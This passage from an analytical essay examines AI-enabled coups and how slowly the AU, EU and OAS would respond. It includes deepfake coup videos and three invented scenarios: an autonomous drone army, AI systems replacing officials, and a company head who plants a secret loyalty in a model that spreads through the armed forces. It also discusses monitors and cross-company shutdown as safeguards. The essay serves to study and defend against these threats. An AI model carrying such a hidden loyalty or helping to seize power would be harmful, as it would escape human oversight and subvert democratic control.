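AI can also make coups harder to recognize. On 9 December 2025 a 17-year-old in Burkina Faso posted a TikTok video in which television journalists appeared to report that an unnamed colonel had seized power in France. The teenager had learned the techniques online, according to News Central TV's *Burkinabe Teen Has No Regrets Over Fake Coup Video*. The clip showed flashing police lights, the Eiffel Tower and a reporter whose channel, according to Abo Marq's *France’s Macron Upset With Facebook After Platform Refuses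 to Delete Fake Coup* (2025), doesn't exist.

The video drew more than 12 million views after someone reposted it on Facebook, according to Euronews' *Paris taken by a coup* (2025). OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Video Falsely Claims Coup in France, Causes International Alarm* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, gives 13 million. The following Sunday, a worried African head of state wrote to President Emmanuel Macron to ask what was going on, heise online's *Fake news about coup* reported. Macron said Facebook had at first refused to take the video down.

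A teenager's false video alarmed a president, who sensibly asked about it. Nobody recalled an ambassador or called an emergency meeting. Even the two days the African Union usually takes to respond leave time to check by phone, and its own diplomats are often in the country. False videos therefore seem unlikely to cause a wrongful suspension unless the capital is cut off.

Fake videos could help coup plotters convince soldiers, which has usually required seizing a television station. A fake video of the top generals endorsing the coup would only have to fool a few dozen commanders for one morning. A threatened president could also broadcast a fake show of support.

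People may also stop believing real recordings. In Gabon, President Ali Bongo, who was recovering from a stroke, looked so stiff in his New Year address for 2019 that critics called it a fake. Soldiers attempted a coup a week later and cited the address as a reason to doubt that he could govern. Later analysis found no good evidence that the address was fake. Such doubts will probably spread. EDMO's *AI-generated disinformation hits a new record* (2026) reports that the AI-made disinformation detected by European fact-checkers reached a record in December 2025.

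### Three illustrations

The cases below are invented, including the times to entrenchment. The response times come from the organizations' actual records.

| Invented case | The clock starts when | Response time on record | Assumed time to entrenchment | Stage that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A general with autonomous weapons, in an AU state | The general takes the capital | AU: median of 2 days to suspend | 3 days | Effect |
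| An elected leader who replaces officials, in an EU state | AI takes over the first office | EU: 2 years to nearly 8 to open Article 7, and no measure under it | 4 years | Decision |
| A company head with hidden control, in the United States | The company builds in the secret loyalty | OAS: 6 days to suspend, counted from a visible coup | Before anyone notices | Recognition |

### A general with autonomous weapons

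In a hypothetical coup, a general controls several hundred armed drones and ground robots from a single post. The machines capture the capital before dawn on a Monday. The African Union condemns the coup that day and suspends the country on Wednesday. By Thursday the machines are guarding every barracks and the president is in a cell.

The response has taken two days, leaving one day for the suspension to have an effect. No defence minister can bring this general down by deserting him, as one did to Guatemala's president in 1993. Even an instant suspension would add only two days, and few officers could do anything useful in that time.

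Force would still work, because an air strike can destroy a control post whether people or machines guard it. But Benin's president was free to ask for Nigerian jets in 2025, while the president in this scenario is not free to ask for help. A neighbour facing hundreds of drones would also need more time and expect heavier losses, so it might well decide to wait.

The three-day assumption could also be too pessimistic. If the drones need imported batteries, spare parts and satellite links, the general isn't safe without stocks that will last for years. Suppliers could shrink the force over some months by withholding these imports, which the AU could not do. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger have all bought Turkish drones since their coups. People fly those drones, but a junta with more autonomous ones would probably depend on its supplier in the same way.

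### An elected leader who replaces officials

A prime minister wins an election on a promise of cheaper government. AI systems take over tax inspections in the first year, the choice of cases for prosecutors in the second, police intelligence in the third and the running of elections in the fourth. Each contract is lawful and saves money. All the systems follow instructions from the prime minister's office.

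If the European Commission moved as fast as it did with Poland, it would open a case two years after the first contested step. If ministers then cut off EU money within seven and a half months, as they did with Hungary, the money would stop with about 16 months to spare. At the pace of Hungary's Article 7 case, the EU would open proceedings almost four years too late.

Sixteen months may not be enough time for outside pressure to work. Hungary's voters removed Viktor Orbán more than three years after the EU first suspended funds, in an election with an honest count. But in this illustration, the prime minister controls the systems that count the votes. Forethought's report identifies electoral commissions as a place where replacing people with obedient AI would be especially dangerous.

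An AI-assisted seizure would also be hard to recognize, since a contract for tax software does not look like a coup. Even when the EU recognized the problem in Poland promptly, no vote followed. The Court of Justice would probably be the best hope, because it can act within weeks and the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of many systems that police forces and courts use. But the Commission would have to sue in the first year or two, while the officials who could return to their jobs were still available.

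### A company head with hidden control

In the last illustration, the head of an American AI company builds a secret loyalty into a model. Defence contractors use the model to write control software, and over three years the loyalty spreads through the armed forces. One night the company head uses it to seize power. The OAS could suspend the United States six days later, as it suspended Honduras after its coup, but for years before that the company head had been in a position to take over.

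The seizure might not even have a clear start date. The president could stay in office, keep the same ambassador at the OAS and do as the company head asked, and would never ask the organization for help. The African Union's definition of an unconstitutional change of government would fit no better, since the closest event on its list is an attack by mercenaries.

Auditors, whistleblowers or rival companies would therefore have to recognize that a seizure was under way. Davidson suggests having one company's AI control a robot while another company's AI can shut it down. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Davidson also described AI monitors that would report suspicious activity to several powerful people, and wanted them in place before progress becomes very fast. Foreign governments could ask to receive these reports too, since they would have more reason than most to distrust the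 results if only Americans saw them.

Hidden control may also be the hardest of the three to achieve, because it faces problems that a president who openly demands obedience does not. Davidson notes that a company keeps records of its training data, that its staff might discover a hidden loyalty by accident, and that someone could invent a better test for it years later. An army also uses hundreds of different systems, and the loyalty would have to survive in enough of them.

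### Leverage over the United States and China

The most advanced AI comes from the United States and China. In April 2025 Forethought's researchers noted that only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led a well-known test of scientific reasoning. In December 2026 those three still had the strongest public models, and Chinese developers were some months behind. Soldiers elsewhere could buy or copy AI for a coup, but exclusive access to the best systems, and secret loyalties built into them, are mainly dangers in the countries where they are developed.

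The OAS could suspend the United States, which is a member, but about ten governments could block this by staying away from the vote. Many members depend on American trade, and the United States provides roughly half of the organization's regular budget. OAS ambassadors could not agree on a resolution about the American attack on Venezuela, and they meet in Washington, which the new rulers would control. The United States would also lose very little if suspended, because it doesn't need the OAS to be heard in the region.

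China belongs to none of the three organizations. The United Nations can suspend a member's rights only if the Security Council recommends it, and China and the United States each have a veto there. It is also unclear what would count as a seizure of power in China. Davidson thinks China and Russia face a very high risk in the long run because their leaders have already removed most checks, but describes the likely result as cementing the existing system. The three organizations' rules do not cover an autocrat who becomes harder to remove.

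Other governments would have to put pressure on either country directly, and such pressure has a poor record against large states. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves within days of its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, but Russia's government was still in power four years later. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that the old American methods no longer work as well even against weaker states, because their governments can turn to China or Russia for money and security.

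The country that leads in AI could also put pressure on everyone else. At present American companies compete to sell AI abroad, which keeps prices down. A dictator could make them all charge the same extortionate price, Davidson suggests, or refuse to sell. There has been a small foretaste. In 2026 the US government blocked foreign nationals from using Fable, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit weaknesses in software, according to the newsletter FutureParty's *Powerful AI Models Could Topple Governments*. (The block doesn't seem to have lasted, since Anthropic made a newer version generally available in November.)

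People outside the leading country therefore have a stake in its constitution but cannot vote on it. The LessWrong post announcing the report, *AI-enabled coups*, suggests that anyone who wanted to rule the world might do best to seize the United States first. One reader replied that AI under a national government would exclude everyone abroad even without a coup, and preferred control by the United Nations. UN control looks very unlikely given the two vetoes. Allied governments could more realistically ask for a role in oversight while Washington still wants their cooperation.

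### Slow adoption, foreign chips and rivals

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change societies over decades. In their essay "AI as Normal Technology", they argue that organizations adapt slowly however fast the technology improves. Factories, for example, took about 40 years to reorganize around electric motors. In a talk based on the essay, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes four stages: developing a new AI method, building a product with it, early use of that product, and later changes in how people work. He stresses the large gap between having a model and having a useful product.

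If they are right, ministries and armies will long continue to employ people, who can desert. Outsiders would also have years to notice the change. Weapons should be among the slowest things to automate, because an army that deploys unreliable robots may lose its own soldiers.

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens replies that readers like the essay mainly because they want it to be true, and that superintelligent AI would bring far greater changes than a normal technology. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer* objects more specifically that when machines replaced muscle, people moved on to work that needed brains, and it is unclear what they would move on to if machines did that too. This bears on how far AI could eventually replace officials, but it doesn't show that ministries would replace them quickly.

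War can make armies adopt new technology fast. Ukraine had few small attack drones when Russia invaded in 2022 and was making more than a million a year by 2024, though people flew nearly all of them. A coup also doesn't need a fully automated army, only a small loyal part of one. Slow adoption of AI is therefore more reassuring about ministries than about a presidential guard, which a determined leader could automate first.

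Dependence on other countries is a stronger reason for hope. Factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips that American AI companies use, with machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. A ruler in Washington could not quickly replace either. But the chips already in American data centres would keep running for years, so an embargo would do most of its damage after the new rulers were entrenched. It would work better as a threat made in advance.

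Trade and finance raise the same difficulty. The new rulers of Honduras in 2009 and Niger in 2023 survived heavy financial pressure even though they had to pay their soldiers. A ruler with fewer soldiers on the payroll could hold out longer on the same reserves. But a country that runs on imported chips has more to lose from isolation than Niger did.

The United States and China could also deter each other. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes an AI race between them that is barely under control, with little sign of an arms control agreement. If a small group took over one of the two countries, the other might retaliate by hacking its data centres, blocking its trade or threatening war. This could stop the group from dominating the world, but it would do much less for the people the group already ruled. China has no interest in restoring the US Congress, and an outside threat would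 give the new rulers a reason to automate the army faster.
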